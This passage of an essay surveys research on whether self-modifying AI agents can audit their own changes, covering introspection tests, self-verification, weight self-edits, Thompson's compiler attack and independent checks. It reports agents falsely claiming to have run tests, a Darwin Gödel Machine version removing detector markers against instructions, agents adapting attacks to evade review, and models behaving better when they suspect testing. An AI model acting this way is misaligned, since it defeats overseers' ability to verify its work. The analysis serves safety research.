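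The best models that Lindsey tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, succeeded in about 20% of trials with the best choice of layer and injection strength. Anthropic's production models raised no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, and the injections didn't make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer yes to unrelated questions. But when Lindsey didn't tell Opus 4.1 what to look for and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. In one failed trial, he injected "ocean", and the model said it detected nothing but then mentioned that the ocean was calm.

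Other researchers have found the same ability in open-weight models. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) injected 821 concepts into two large models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials at the best layer, but it named the right concept in at most 14% at any layer. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple".

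Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. Their control questions also show that the reports are fragile. In one setting where Qwen detected injections well, it also claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. It reported injected thoughts more often than that, so a tendency to say yes doesn't fully explain its reports of injections. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that this tendency explained the whole effect in a much smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B.

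In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) ask whether models detect an intervention on their activations or only an unusual state. The two always occur together in Lindsey's design, so they added trials that used the prompt alone, rather than an injection into its activations, to push the model towards a concept. Four open-weight models often reported an injection in these trials, even after being instructed to tell the two apart.

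This confusion would matter in an audit. If supplier A has bribed the inspectors, the purchasing agent should throw out their reports. If the agent's updater counts reports twice, the agent should repair the updater. If the same alarm goes off in both cases, the agent has a reason to investigate but can't tell from the alarm which remedy to use.

A model may also have a useful signal and not report it. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traced how an open model, Gemma 3 27B, detects injected disturbances. By default, some of the model's internal features produce the answer "no", and other features suppress them in response to a disturbance. When the researchers removed a component of the activations associated with refusing requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%.

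After the change, we can be more confident that nothing was injected when the model reports nothing, but less confident in the injections it does report. Suppose that half of all trials contain an injection. If the model reports nothing, the chance of an injection falls from 50% to 47% for the original Gemma and to 28% for the altered one. When the altered model reports an injection, there is about a 10% chance that there was none, whereas the original gave no false reports in these tests.

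The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the training. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's sensitivity to injections rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. An auditor who tried a single prompt could have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't detect injections.

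Even accurate reports may need only a shallow ability. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, disturbed its activations at one of them, and asked which it was. They also trained a *probe*, a simple outside classifier that reads the model's activations, to answer the same question. They tested both at different points in the model's training:

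| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion words or word fragments | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in training, then, the model contained the information but didn't use it. Rubin and colleagues also found that the probe could locate the disturbance 37% of the time in a network with random weights, well above chance. The disturbance was four times the size of a typical activation, and one that large leaves traces that are easy to find. When they introduced it a few layers later, the finished model's accuracy dropped to 38%. A fault in how a model weighs evidence might leave no obvious trace, so we can't tell from these results whether a model would notice one.

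Researchers can also test a model's self-knowledge by having it predict its own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. They also trained a second model to predict the first, using records of the first model's behaviour. The first model predicted itself more accurately than the second did, which suggests that it used information that wasn't in the records. According to Agolli, self-prediction worked only on simple tasks.

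Other experiments found no such advantage. According to the same survey, Song and colleagues (2025) compared models' judgments of whether sentences were grammatical with the probabilities the models assigned to them. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models'. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) cites a similar failure, in which models predicted their own sampling temperature (a setting that controls how random their output is) no better than they predicted other models'.

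Singh and colleagues point out that Binder's result is expected if the model predicts its behavior by running the same process it would use in the real situation. This would give accurate predictions but wouldn't help much with an audit. The faulty purchasing agent could correctly predict that it would choose A again, because its prediction would repeat the same double counting.

### Noticing an error

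Models often contain more information about their mistakes than their outputs show. Agolli cites an experiment in which Orgad and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier on a model's internal states as it produced answers. The classifier ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one in 85% of pairs, compared with 74% for the model's own judgment of whether its answers were true. Guessing would score 50%.

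Those figures come from one model and one set of questions, and the classifiers worked poorly when Orgad and colleagues tested them on other datasets. Training such a classifier also requires examples with known answers, which the model can't supply if its own judgment is in doubt. Still, the gap suggests that a model could detect its errors better if it had better access to its own states.

Agents that work on a computer can also find errors by running their work and seeing what happens. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents that carry out tasks by typing commands. In one example, an agent works on a script that has to wait until a database is ready. The agent writes code to read the database's address, tries the script, and gets an error because the code treats part of the address as the database's name. It then repairs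 the script and tests it again.

To measure how often this works, Luo and colleagues had language models find the first point in each run where the agent had a complete solution, and classify what its later checks concluded. They then rebuilt the computer's state at that point and ran the benchmark's official test on it. This gave them both the agent's verdict and the right answer for the same piece of work:

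| Question | Average over the ten agents |
|---|---|
| Does the agent check its first complete solution? | 99.5% |
| If the solution is wrong, does the check find an error? | 61.4% |
| If the solution is right, does it pass? | 90.3% |
| If the check finds an error, is the solution really wrong? | 92.7% |
| If the solution passes, is it really right? | 51.5% |
| If the check correctly finds an error, does the agent repair it? | 49.4% |

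A failed check is again better evidence than a passed one. By these averages, a reported error multiplies the odds that the solution is wrong by roughly 6 or 7, while a pass multiplies the odds that it is right by only about 2.4. Only half of the passing solutions were right because most first solutions were wrong, and many of those still passed. The same checks would look more trustworthy on easier tasks.

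Checking was still useful. The agents' success rates rose by an average of 25 percentage points between their first complete solutions and their final ones. Luo and colleagues also had three smaller models attempt tasks, had a stronger model check and repair each one's work, and trained each smaller model on the stronger model's checks and repairs. This raised the smaller models' success rates by 10 to 17 points. But the method relied on a stronger model, and on the official test to select which examples to keep.

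Luo and colleagues' figures don't show why so many errors go undetected. One likely reason is that an agent that misunderstands a task will build the same misunderstanding into both its solution and its tests.

An agent can also check its beliefs before it acts on them. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent may store an unsupported belief in memory and reuse it, so that one bad inference affects many later decisions. The paper's method, SAVeR, generates several candidate beliefs from the viewpoints of different personas. It then looks for places where a belief violates logic or goes beyond the evidence, and makes small repairs that must meet explicit criteria. On six datasets, the agent's reasoning became more faithful to the evidence and its task performance remained competitive.

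Yuan and colleagues criticise methods that accept whatever most of a model's attempts agree on, because attempts can agree and still be unfaithful to the evidence. SAVeR checks for specific violations instead. This works better for catching a double-counted report, if the agent recognises double counting as a violation. The purchasing agent that thinks inspectors are biased against its last choice would consider the extra weight correct, so it might find nothing to repair.

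### Noticing that one has been changed

An injected thought lasts for part of a conversation, and the model can detect it because it doesn't fit the rest of what the model is processing. Fine-tuning changes the weights that do the processing, so afterwards the altered behaviour is normal for the model. To detect the change, the model would need some trace of how it used to behave.

Lindsey found that models do sometimes consult a trace of this kind within a conversation. He inserted an irrelevant word, "bread", as Opus 4.1's answer to a question, then asked the model whether it had meant to say that. The model called the word an accident. But when he also injected the representation of bread into the model's activations from before the answer, it accepted the word as intentional.

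The model apparently compared what it had said with what it had been about to say. This is a sensible way to detect tampering, but it fails if someone tampers with both. Similarly, a self-modifying agent might compare its present judgments with a log of its earlier ones. That comparison would be worthless if the rewrite that changed its judgments also altered the log.

Models can also describe some behaviours they acquired through fine-tuning. Lederman and Mahowald report that Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models to behave in particular ways, such as making risky decisions. The models could describe these tendencies when asked, although nobody had trained them to do so. An agent with this ability could learn something about an update without waiting to see its effects.

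In a more exact test that Singh and colleagues describe, Plunkett and colleagues (2025) trained models to make choices by giving randomly selected weights to different features of the options. The models reported those weights accurately, and they couldn't have guessed them from common sense because the weights were random. But Plunkett and colleagues allow that training may also have stored a description of the weights, in which case the models wouldn't be observing their decisions as they made them. A stored description could go out of date if a later update changed the behaviour but not the description.

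A model may also be able to describe a tendency without noticing that it is new. A model that now takes risks might correctly call itself a risk-taker but be unable to report that it was cautious last week. Asking it the same questions before and after each update would reveal the change, as long as it answered honestly. But fine-tuning can change the answers directly. Someone who trained a model to write insecure code could also train it to describe its values in reassuring terms, and then the comparison would not reveal the change.

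Changes can reach a successor through data that seem harmless. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) gave a "teacher" model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model fine-tuned on those numbers came to prefer owls too, although the numbers contained no reference to owls. The effect largely disappeared when teacher and student started from different base models.

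A self-improving agent that trains its successor on its own output will usually meet the conditions for the effect. If the agent has drifted, it may pass the drift on unintentionally, and reading the training data won't necessarily reveal it. The agent could test the successor for particular traits, but it would have to know which traits to test for, and it might see nothing wrong with traits that it shares with the successor.

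### Judging whether a change was good

Some systems now test their own modifications and keep the ones that pass. For an audit, the most important facts about each test are what the system compares the modified version with and whether the system could interfere with the comparison.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2025, is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It uses benchmark scores instead of the Gödel machine's proofs. It keeps an archive of earlier versions, modifies some of them, and tests the results on programming tasks. Its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20% to 50%. Hyperagents and the Red Queen Gödel Machine, both described earlier, also rely on scores.

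An agent that can change its own evaluation can raise its score without improving its behaviour, as a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine shows. Some versions claimed to have run tests that they hadn't run. The researchers added markers that let a detector catch these false claims, then asked the system to reduce them. One version scored well by removing the markers, despite instructions not to, instead of fixing the problem.

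*Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that edits its own weights but has less opportunity to cheat. The agent, a 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, does household tasks in a text-based simulation, such as cooling a mug and putting it in a cabinet. It works in "days", and between them it has a "night" to study its record and try to improve itself. It writes a short program that changes its weights, instead of using ordinary training, and then tests the result.

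Each test runs the edited agent and the previous night's version on the same practice tasks with the same random seeds. The system reports any difference within two standard errors as noise. Before the agent can keep an edit, both versions must also attempt 256 reserved tasks that the agent can't request for its tests. It should then keep the edit only if the fault it was meant to fix has clearly become less common and the number of completed tasks hasn't clearly fallen.

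The agent kept one edit in four nights. It found that in about a third of its practice steps, it reasoned until it hit the length limit without taking an action. It traced this habit to a pattern in its internal states. It first edited the wrong part of the network, then the right part in the wrong direction. After 13 paired tests it had an edit that worked, and the share of wasted steps on the reserved tasks fell by 6.3 percentage points.

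The researchers then compared the self-edited agent with the original on separate tasks that were not used on any night. The edited agent completed 45.2% of them and the original completed 41.6%, a modest but real gain with a 95% interval of 1.9 to 5.2 points. On the fourth night, another edit looked good in practice but showed no improvement on the reserved tasks, so the agent withdrew it. As intended, the reserved tasks stopped the agent from keeping an edit that suited only the tasks it had studied.

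Smaller models in the same family didn't manage this. The 4-billion-parameter version found nothing that helped and withdrew. The 9-billion version edited itself without completing a single test, and its edit failed the confirmation, so a model can evidently change its own weights without being able to judge the change.

Comparing each night's results only with the previous night's can miss small losses that add up, as in the thought experiment where Gandhi becomes a murderer one pill at a time. In the researchers' final comparison, the edit changed the outcome of 27.4% of paired episodes, with 15.5% going from failure to success and 11.9% from success to failure. If single runs of the 256 reserved tasks vary as much, the standard error of the change in completion rate is about 3.3 points, and only a loss of more than about 6.5 points would be clear. An edit that reduced wasted steps but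 lowered the completion rate by 3 points would usually pass. Ten such edits could lower it by 30 points without a clear loss on any single night. The experiment kept only one edit, so it doesn't test whether losses add up this way.

A fixed baseline avoids the problem. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) measure how far a model has moved from its initial version. They tested Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in programming, mathematics and truthfulness, with up to 20 improvement cycles per task. In each cycle, the model received feedback on its last answer and tried to improve it. This is a limited form of self-improvement, because each "improved model" has a new prompt but the same weights.

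After each cycle, they compared the new answer with the first one and calculated a Goal Drift Index:

$$\text{GDI} = 0.38\,\Delta_{\text{meaning}} + 0.29\,\Delta_{\text{distribution}} + 0.21\,\Delta_{\text{structure}} + 0.12\,\Delta_{\text{vocabulary}}$$

Each Δ is a distance from the initial model's output. The meaning term compares numerical representations of the two answers. The distribution term compares sets of recent answers, the structure term covers things like length and lists, and the vocabulary term covers how often each word appears. Sahoo and colleagues chose the weights to match people's judgments of drift on a small set of tasks, and the process stops if the index passes a threshold of 0.44. The averages stayed between 0.32 and 0.36, while scores rose by 18% in programming, 17% in mathematics and 4% in truthfulness. (The paper reports in one place that 27.5% of tasks converged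 and in another that 91.5% did, so its account of when improvement stops is unreliable.)

The index measures changes in text, which may have little to do with changes in goals. Suppose a model that used to advise a shop to tell customers about a fault now advises it not to, in almost the same words. If each of the four distances were 0.05, the index would be 0.05, far below the threshold. If the model instead kept its honest advice but gave it as a long bulleted list, the distances might be 0.3 for meaning, 0.4 for distribution, 0.9 for structure and 0.6 for vocabulary. The index would then be 0.49, and the process would stop. These distances are invented, but the formula allows both results.

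Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the index also can't reveal bad values the model had from the start. The model received feedback from the drift analysis. It couldn't edit the formula, but a more capable model might learn to keep its text similar while changing what it recommended.

The three systems compare as follows:

| System | Standard of comparison | What it measures | What the agent can influence |
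|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores of versions in an archive | Programming tasks solved | Its own code, which in the side experiment included the detector's markers |
| Household agent | The previous night's version | Completed tasks and wasted steps | Its practice tests and the final decision, but not the choice of reserved tasks |
| Goal Drift Index | The initial model's answers | Changes in text | Its answers, with feedback from the index |

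In their position paper *Truly Self-Improving Agents Require Intrinsic Metacognitive Learning*, Liu and van der Schaar (2025) argue that fixed evaluations like these will hold agents back. Most self-improving agents rely on loops that people designed, and a loop that works for reasoning problems may not work for motor skills. An agent may also become better at producing solutions than its fixed evaluation is at judging them. Liu and van der Schaar want agents to do more of the deciding about what to learn and whether they have learned it, while sharing responsibility with people.

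A fixed test can become obsolete, and an agent may well be the first to notice. But the version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that removed the detector's markers also revised its own evaluation. Allowing an agent to propose new tests but not remove old ones could keep some of the benefit at less risk.

### Why values are harder to test

Agents can test their performance without relying on their own opinion of it, because the household simulation shows whether the mug is in the cabinet and a programming benchmark shows whether the code passes. No similar signal shows whether an agent still pursues the same goals as before.

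Sahoo and colleagues used explicit rules as well as the drift index. They found no violations in programming or mathematics, where a rule might require that code be syntactically valid. In the truthfulness tasks they counted 170 violations, including 91 fabrications and 48 cases of overconfidence. Truthfulness also improved the least. They note that checking truthfulness often requires human evaluation, and that rules for many ethical properties are hard to write.

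An agent can even score higher on a performance test after a change for the worse. Suppose the household agent's owner wants it to handle dishes gently, and an edit makes it work faster by removing that concern. Dishes can't break in the simulation, so the edited agent would complete more tasks in fewer steps and pass every comparison with its earlier self. Given what Betley and colleagues found, asking the agent whether it still cares about the dishes might reveal the change, but only if the edit had left its description of itself accurate. The researchers could add breakable dishes to the simulation, but they would first have to suspect a problem with how the agent handles dishes.

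## Checks placed outside the part that changes

An agent can have its rewrites judged by something they don't change, such as a fixed set of tests, a saved copy of itself or a person. This helps only if the checker examines the right thing. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a fault that even the most careful reader of a program's source code would miss.

### A flaw with no trace in the source

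A compiler translates human-readable source code into an executable that a computer can run. Programmers often write a compiler in the language it compiles, so each version translates the next. *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984) starts with a harmless consequence of this. A programmer wants the C compiler to recognise "\v" as a vertical tab, which has the character code 11. She first has to write 11 into the compiler's source. After compiling and installing that version, she can replace the number with "\v", because the installed compiler already translates "\v" as 11. The number no longer appears in this part of the source, but every later version inherits it. Thompson calls this "as close to a 'learning' program as I have seen".

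He then used the same trick for an attack. He added code to the compiler that recognised the Unix login program and made it accept a password he knew. Anybody reading the compiler's source would have noticed this code, so he added a second piece, which recognised the compiler's own source and inserted both pieces into the executable. After compiling and installing this version, he could delete both from the source. Anyone who recompiled the clean source with the installed compiler would put the flaw back. According to Wheeler's *Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), Thompson tried this on another group at Bell Labs, who never detected it.

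Self-modifying agents have a similar gap between what people can read and what produces the agent's behavior. According to Tallam, editing an agent's self-description changes an instruction, while editing its weights changes the interpreter of that instruction. A fault in the weights could pass to every successor the agent trains, even if all its written files are clean. Thompson concluded that "you can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." A self-modifying agent may have created all of its current code, but it did so using the faculties that are in question.

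### Compiling twice

Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a test for Thompson's attack from an idea that Henry Spencer had posted in 1998. Call the suspect executable A and its published source *s*. In the simplest case, A is supposed to be what a compiler built from *s* produces when it compiles *s*. The tester also needs a second compiler, T, which can compile *s* but has a different origin. The test has four steps:

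1. Compile *s* with A. The result should be identical to A. If it isn't, the tester doesn't yet control everything that affects the output, such as embedded timestamps. A corrupted compiler can pass this step too.
2. Compile *s* with T to get a new compiler, A₁. T translates in its own way, so A₁ will be a different file from A, but it should behave as *s* prescribes.
3. Compile *s* again, this time with A₁, to get A₂.
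4. Compare A₂ with A, bit by bit.

If *c*(*s*, X) is the result of compiling *s* with X, the last step asks whether

$$A = c\big(s,\; c(s, T)\big)$$

If A has not been tampered with, A and A₁ translate by the same rules, so they turn *s* into the same file and A₂ matches A. If A contains Thompson's flaw, A₂ does not contain it, because steps 2 and 3 did not use A, and so the two files differ.

Wheeler formally proved that the method works and demonstrated it on four compilers, including the widely used GCC and a small one that was deliberately corrupted. The proof assumes that T interprets the language in the way *s* requires, and that the compiler *s* describes always produces the same output from the same input. It also assumes that nothing in T, the computers, the comparison program or the way the tester obtained the files interferes with the result. T can still be slow, or even malicious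 towards other programs. Somebody also has to check *s* itself for an attack, since a match shows only that A corresponds to its source.

Wheeler argues for keeping T as a separate check, so that an attacker has to corrupt both compilers. Building every new version with T and skipping the test may seem simpler if T is trustworthy, but an attacker would then have to corrupt only T.

One successful test doesn't cover later releases. In what Wheeler calls a "pop-up" attack, the attacker adds self-perpetuating code to the source of version 2 and removes it from version 3. Someone who reads only versions 1 and 3 finds nothing wrong, even though version 2 compiled version 3 and passed on the flaw. In the Hyperagents experiment, the instruction to skip certificate checks likewise outlasted the poisoned benchmark. An auditor therefore has to examine every change or rerun the test on every release.

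The attack could also be below the compiler, in the operating system or the processor. In a mailing-list discussion of Wheeler's dissertation, Evron (2009) wrote that the chain of trust can go on forever, until "you take something on blind faith". Wheeler replied that testers can define "compiler" more broadly to include more of the system. That lets them test more components, but they still need some trusted equipment to run the test.

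### Where the comparison with compilers stops

A version of Wheeler's test might work for a trained model. If training were exactly repeatable, somebody could rerun it from the published data and code on separately built software, then compare the weights. A match would be good evidence that the weights came from the stated recipe. But training data doesn't specify what a model will learn in the way that source code specifies what a compiler does. For example, nobody could have found a preference for owls by reading the number sequences in Cloud and colleagues' experiment.

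Values also lack an exact specification. Wheeler's last step works because *s* determines every bit of the correct output. Suppose two separately trained agents disagree about whether a shop should tell customers about a minor fault. Neither answer is a standard for judging the other, and even if the agents agreed, both could be wrong. Wheeler's check also needs the right result for only one input, the compiler's own source, while an audit of values has to cover situations nobody has listed.

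An outside check can be exact about whether an agent's beliefs follow from its assumptions, but the assumptions need evidence of their own. Suppose each of the purchasing agent's ten inspection reports is right two times in three. A second program, written by somebody else, could calculate exactly what the agent should conclude from the reports and expose its double counting. The program couldn't determine whether the inspectors really are right two times in three.

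### Provers that replace their own checkers

Perrier (2026) argues in *Deconstructing Superintelligence* that the part of a system doing the modifying must stay unmodified, at least while the change takes place. Perrier notes that a Gödel machine keeps the background for its proofs fixed, while systems like the Darwin Gödel Machine keep their benchmarks fixed. Designers can try to make this fixed part small enough for people to inspect. Some theorem provers do this with a *kernel*, a short program that checks every step of every proof. The rest of the prover can be large, complex and full of bugs, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof.

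Milawa, a prover that Jared Davis built for his 2009 dissertation, can even replace its proof checker. It starts with a simple checker that accepts only small proof steps. Davis wrote a second checker that accepts larger steps, and had the first check a proof that anything the second accepts can also be proved in small steps. Milawa could then switch to the second checker, use it to verify a third, more capable one, and so on.

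The Löbian obstacle doesn't stop this, because Milawa proves only that each new checker accepts nothing that the original logic couldn't prove. This is a claim about the existence of proofs, and it doesn't require Milawa to prove that everything it proves is true. Davis can therefore add as many checkers as he likes without losing logical strength. The last checker is much faster to work with, but it is no more trustworthy than the original logic.

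Someone outside Milawa has to show that the original logic is sound. Magnus Myreen and Davis did so in 2014 using HOL4, a separate prover. Researchers have used HOL4 in the same way for CakeML, a compiler for a language in the ML family, and for Candle, a prover that runs on CakeML:

| Program | What its developers proved in HOL4 | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Milawa | Every statement it accepts is true in its logic, down to the machine code that runs it | HOL4 is sound, the processor matches its mathematical model, and the operating system behaves |
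| CakeML | The machine code it produces behaves as the source program prescribes, unless it runs out of memory | The same |
| Candle | Every theorem it produces follows from the rules of higher-order logic | The same; to conclude that the theorems are true, also that a large enough universe of sets exists |

CakeML's developers addressed Thompson's compiler attack by running the compiler on its own source inside HOL4's logic. The resulting executable has a proof connecting it to the source, and no other compiler translated it. But HOL4 runs on an ordinary ML compiler that nobody has verified, and a flaw there could in principle make HOL4 accept a false theorem. An attack through that compiler would have to be very specific, but the proofs don't rule it out.

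A verified kernel would let an agent rewrite everything else and still be confident that the proofs it acts on are valid. It wouldn't help the chess agent whose axioms include a false belief about biased inspectors, because that agent's proof was already valid.

### What Rice's theorem forbids

No general checker can read any proposed updater, in any form, and correctly decide whether it is sound. This follows from a theorem Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953: if a property concerns what a program computes rather than how its code looks, and some programs have the property while others lack it, then no program can correctly decide, for all programs, which of them have it.

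No program can always tell whether an updater gives the right answer for every set of reports. Suppose a checker could. Take any program P, and build an updater that runs P, ignores its output, and then applies Bayes' rule. This updater always gives the right answer if P eventually stops, and never answers if P runs forever. Checking the updater would therefore show whether P stops, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every P.

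It makes no difference whether the checker is inside the agent or outside it, or how intelligent it is. (A real computer has finite memory, so a checker could in principle try every state, but for anything of useful size this would take far too long.)

However, the theorem applies only to a checker that has to reach the right verdict on every program. A useful checker can reject whatever it can't verify, and designers can require the agent to write its updates in a form that is easy to verify. The purchasing agent's updater might have to be a table of four numbers, which give the factor by which each report shifts the odds towards the supplier it favours. The faulty updater would look like this:

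| | After choosing A | After choosing B |
|---|---|---|
| Report for A | 4 | 2 |
| Report for B | 2 | 4 |

A checker that requires the two columns to be the same would find the double counting without running anything. But it would also reject an updater whose inspectors really did judge a supplier more harshly because of the last choice, and it would prevent the agent from adopting any better method that didn't fit in the table. A more flexible rule would let the agent write any program, as long as it supplied a proof for the kernel to check. The kernel would still reject some sound programs because the agent couldn't find proofs for them.

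Today's neural networks don't come in such a form. Pu and colleagues mention compact proofs that certify the performance of a small transformer (the kind of network behind language models). But people who want an outside check on a large model mostly have to rely on tests.

### Freezing the evaluator

Pu and colleagues distinguish evaluators by who controls them. An agent may write its own tests, the evaluator may evolve with the agent, or the evaluator may stay fixed, out of the agent's reach. They cite an experiment by Guo and colleagues (2026) in which agents rewrote both their policies and their tests. Results on the agents' own tests could stay favourable while performance on sealed tests got worse. Letting an outside test decide which changes to accept reduced the losses.

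An agent that can't edit a frozen test can still learn about it from its results. After many rounds, its proposals may suit the test's questions and nothing else. A method called REUSE limits this by showing the agent only whether each proposal was accepted. Ten such answers can steer the agent in at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, different ways, so the evaluator can set a threshold strict enough to allow for all of them. Detailed feedback would be more useful to an honest agent, but Pu and colleagues report that research agents told to evade review used such feedback to adapt their attacks.

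Another outside check is to compare the modified agent with a saved earlier version. Pu and colleagues describe TeSearch, a method that searches for small sets of tests that are good at revealing differences. On one coding agent, TeSearch's tests rejected 59.9% of the revisions that changed the agent's behavior, while the project's existing tests rejected 25.3%. TeSearch's tests also wrongly rejected 4% of the revisions that did not change its behavior. A rejection therefore makes the odds that behavior has changed about 15 times higher, while a pass only cuts those odds by somewhat more than half. The tests also don't show whether a change was for the better.

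Pu and colleagues recommend testing a change to *U*, the procedure that revises how the agent learns, by starting two copies of the agent from the same state, one with the old *U* and one with the new. Both copies then improve themselves with the same budget and take the same final tests. Chen and colleagues (2026) found 26 studies of recursive self-improvement in their review that claimed to have improved an improvement procedure, but only four compared the old and new procedures with identical starting points and matched budgets.

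The saved version may already carry the fault. Wheeler notes the same problem with compilers, where an older copy of A can serve as T, but the test is weaker because an attacker may have corrupted their common ancestor. If the purchasing agent has double-counted since its first day, every saved copy will double-count too, and comparing them won't reveal the fault. Even restoring a clean copy has limits. Pu and colleagues cite experiments in which harmful skills remained after the records they came from were deleted, and restoring old code doesn't undo what the agent has already done in the world.

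### Revising the evaluator without losing the standard

A frozen evaluator will eventually block a real improvement. A better coding agent might fail the old tests because it solves a problem in a way they weren't designed to accept. Freezing the top level of a learning algorithm has the same drawback. But if the evaluator changes with the agent, a higher score may mean only that the standard has dropped.

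To compare an agent's old and new evaluators, Pu and colleagues propose freezing a set of candidate agents and scoring all of them with both evaluators and with a protected reference that the agent can't influence. Suppose the old evaluator accepts 40 of 100 frozen candidates, and the new one accepts the same 40 plus 20 others. Those figures don't show which evaluator is better. If the reference approves 17 of the extra 20, the old evaluator was too strict, but if it approves only 3, the new one is too lax.

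The reference can be much slower and more expensive than an ordinary evaluator because it is needed only when somebody wants to change the evaluator. It might be a panel of experts or a long trial under real conditions. To save money, an auditor might send it only the 20 disputed candidates. This would settle which evaluator handles those better, but it would miss any bad candidate among the 40 that both evaluators accept.

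### When the checker is at fault

Outside checkers contain mistakes too, and Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) measured how many in *OpenComputer*. They built tests for AI agents that operate desktop software, such as spreadsheets and browsers. Each test has a checker program that inspects the files and settings the agent leaves behind. AI agents wrote these checkers and tried them on the real applications before anyone relied on them.

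The researchers then ran an agent on 450 fairly easy tasks and had a coded checker and a language model separately judge each result. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The researchers found that the checker was wrong in 76 of these cases, so at least 17% of the tasks had a faulty check. An automated repair process fixed 68 of the 76 within three attempts, 47 of them on the first. It could edit the checker and its documentation, but not the task, the expected outcome or the record of what the agent had done, so it could not remove a disagreement by changing what was being checked.

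On a separate set of 120 tasks with human verdicts, the checkers' agreement with people rose from 85.2% to 94.1%, or 113 tasks. A language-model judge agreed with people on only 95. A judge that is worse overall can therefore still help find errors in a better one, as long as it makes different mistakes.

The process can't find mistakes that the checker and the language model share. Wei and colleagues examined the 159 disagreements, but not the 291 tasks on which both gave the same verdict. The process also depends on correctly deciding whether the checker or the language model was wrong, because otherwise a repair could copy the language model's error into the checker. Some outcomes were hard to check in code, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly joins the right two boxes. Wei and colleagues left 17 tasks of this kind out of the benchmark, and most questions about an agent's values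 are harder to specify than these.

### What a second check adds

Suppose that two checks each miss 20% of corruptions. If their failures are independent, both miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss exactly the same corruptions, both miss 20%, and the second check adds nothing. Now suppose that half of each check's misses come from shared faults that fool every check, and that the other half are independent of one another. The share of corruptions that gets past all the checks is then as follows:

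| Number of checks | Independent misses | Half the misses shared | All misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% | 20% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 10.0% | 20% |

In the middle column, a second check is worth having, but adding more of the same kind never brings the figure below 10%. Extra checks also block more of the sound updates. If each check independently fails 5% of sound updates, and a single failure blocks an update, then two checks block nearly 10% of sound updates and five block about 23%.

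In *N-version programming*, several teams write a program to the same specification, and the system uses the majority output. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, tested whether such versions fail independently, using 27 separately written versions of one program. When one version failed on an input, the others were more likely than chance to fail on it too. Wheeler suggests that different programmers may stumble over the same difficult part of a specification. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with many versions again because language models have made code cheap to write. If one model writes all the versions, they may well have even more mistakes in common.

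Testing can't establish that two checks fail independently when failures are very rare. Butler and Finelli argue this for life-critical software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. Suppose each check misses one corruption in 1,000. If the checks are independent, both will miss one in a million. An auditor who plants 10,000 corruptions should then expect 0.01 joint misses, or 0.1 if joint misses are ten times as common. She will probably see none in either case, so she can't tell from the experiment which is true.

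She can do better by choosing checks that catch different faults. For the purchasing agent, the replay test catches double counting, and counting torn gloves catches misfiled reports. If each check caught everything the other missed, no corruption would pass both, compared with 4% if the checks were independent. But to choose checks this way, she needs some idea of which faults are likely.

Adding human reviewers doesn't guarantee diversity either. Pu and colleagues point out that a research agent may control the experiment, the scoring and the final report, in which case its reviewers are judging an account the agent wrote. In one audit they cite, some ways of cheating an evaluation got past a second panel that shared no members with the first. They also describe simulated conversations in which training on user feedback led models to manipulate the users. One reviewer who can rerun the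 experiment from the raw data is a much better check than three who read the same summary.

### Tests that the model recognises

A frozen test also relies on the agent behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. An agent may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. An auditor who can't rule this out learns less from the agent's good behavior, even if the agent would have behaved just as well untested.

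Suppose that a model commits no violations in 1,000 test cases but mentions the possibility of a test in 960 of them. If every case counts, an auditor can be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 0.3%. If she counts only the 40 cases in which the model didn't mention a test, she can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 7%. Even these 40 may not be safe to count, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Suspicion also complicates comparisons with a saved earlier version, because a new version that suspects tests more often may look better behaved in them without having improved.

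Tools that read a model's internal activity might get around this, since they don't depend on the model's behavior or reports. Early in OLMo's training, for example, Rubin and colleagues' probe could locate a disturbance that the model couldn't report. But such tools can also mislead. Pu and colleagues cite research in which changing a model's activations affected its behavior through paths that are normally inactive. Such an experiment may seem to explain the behavior without showing how the model ordinarily produces it.

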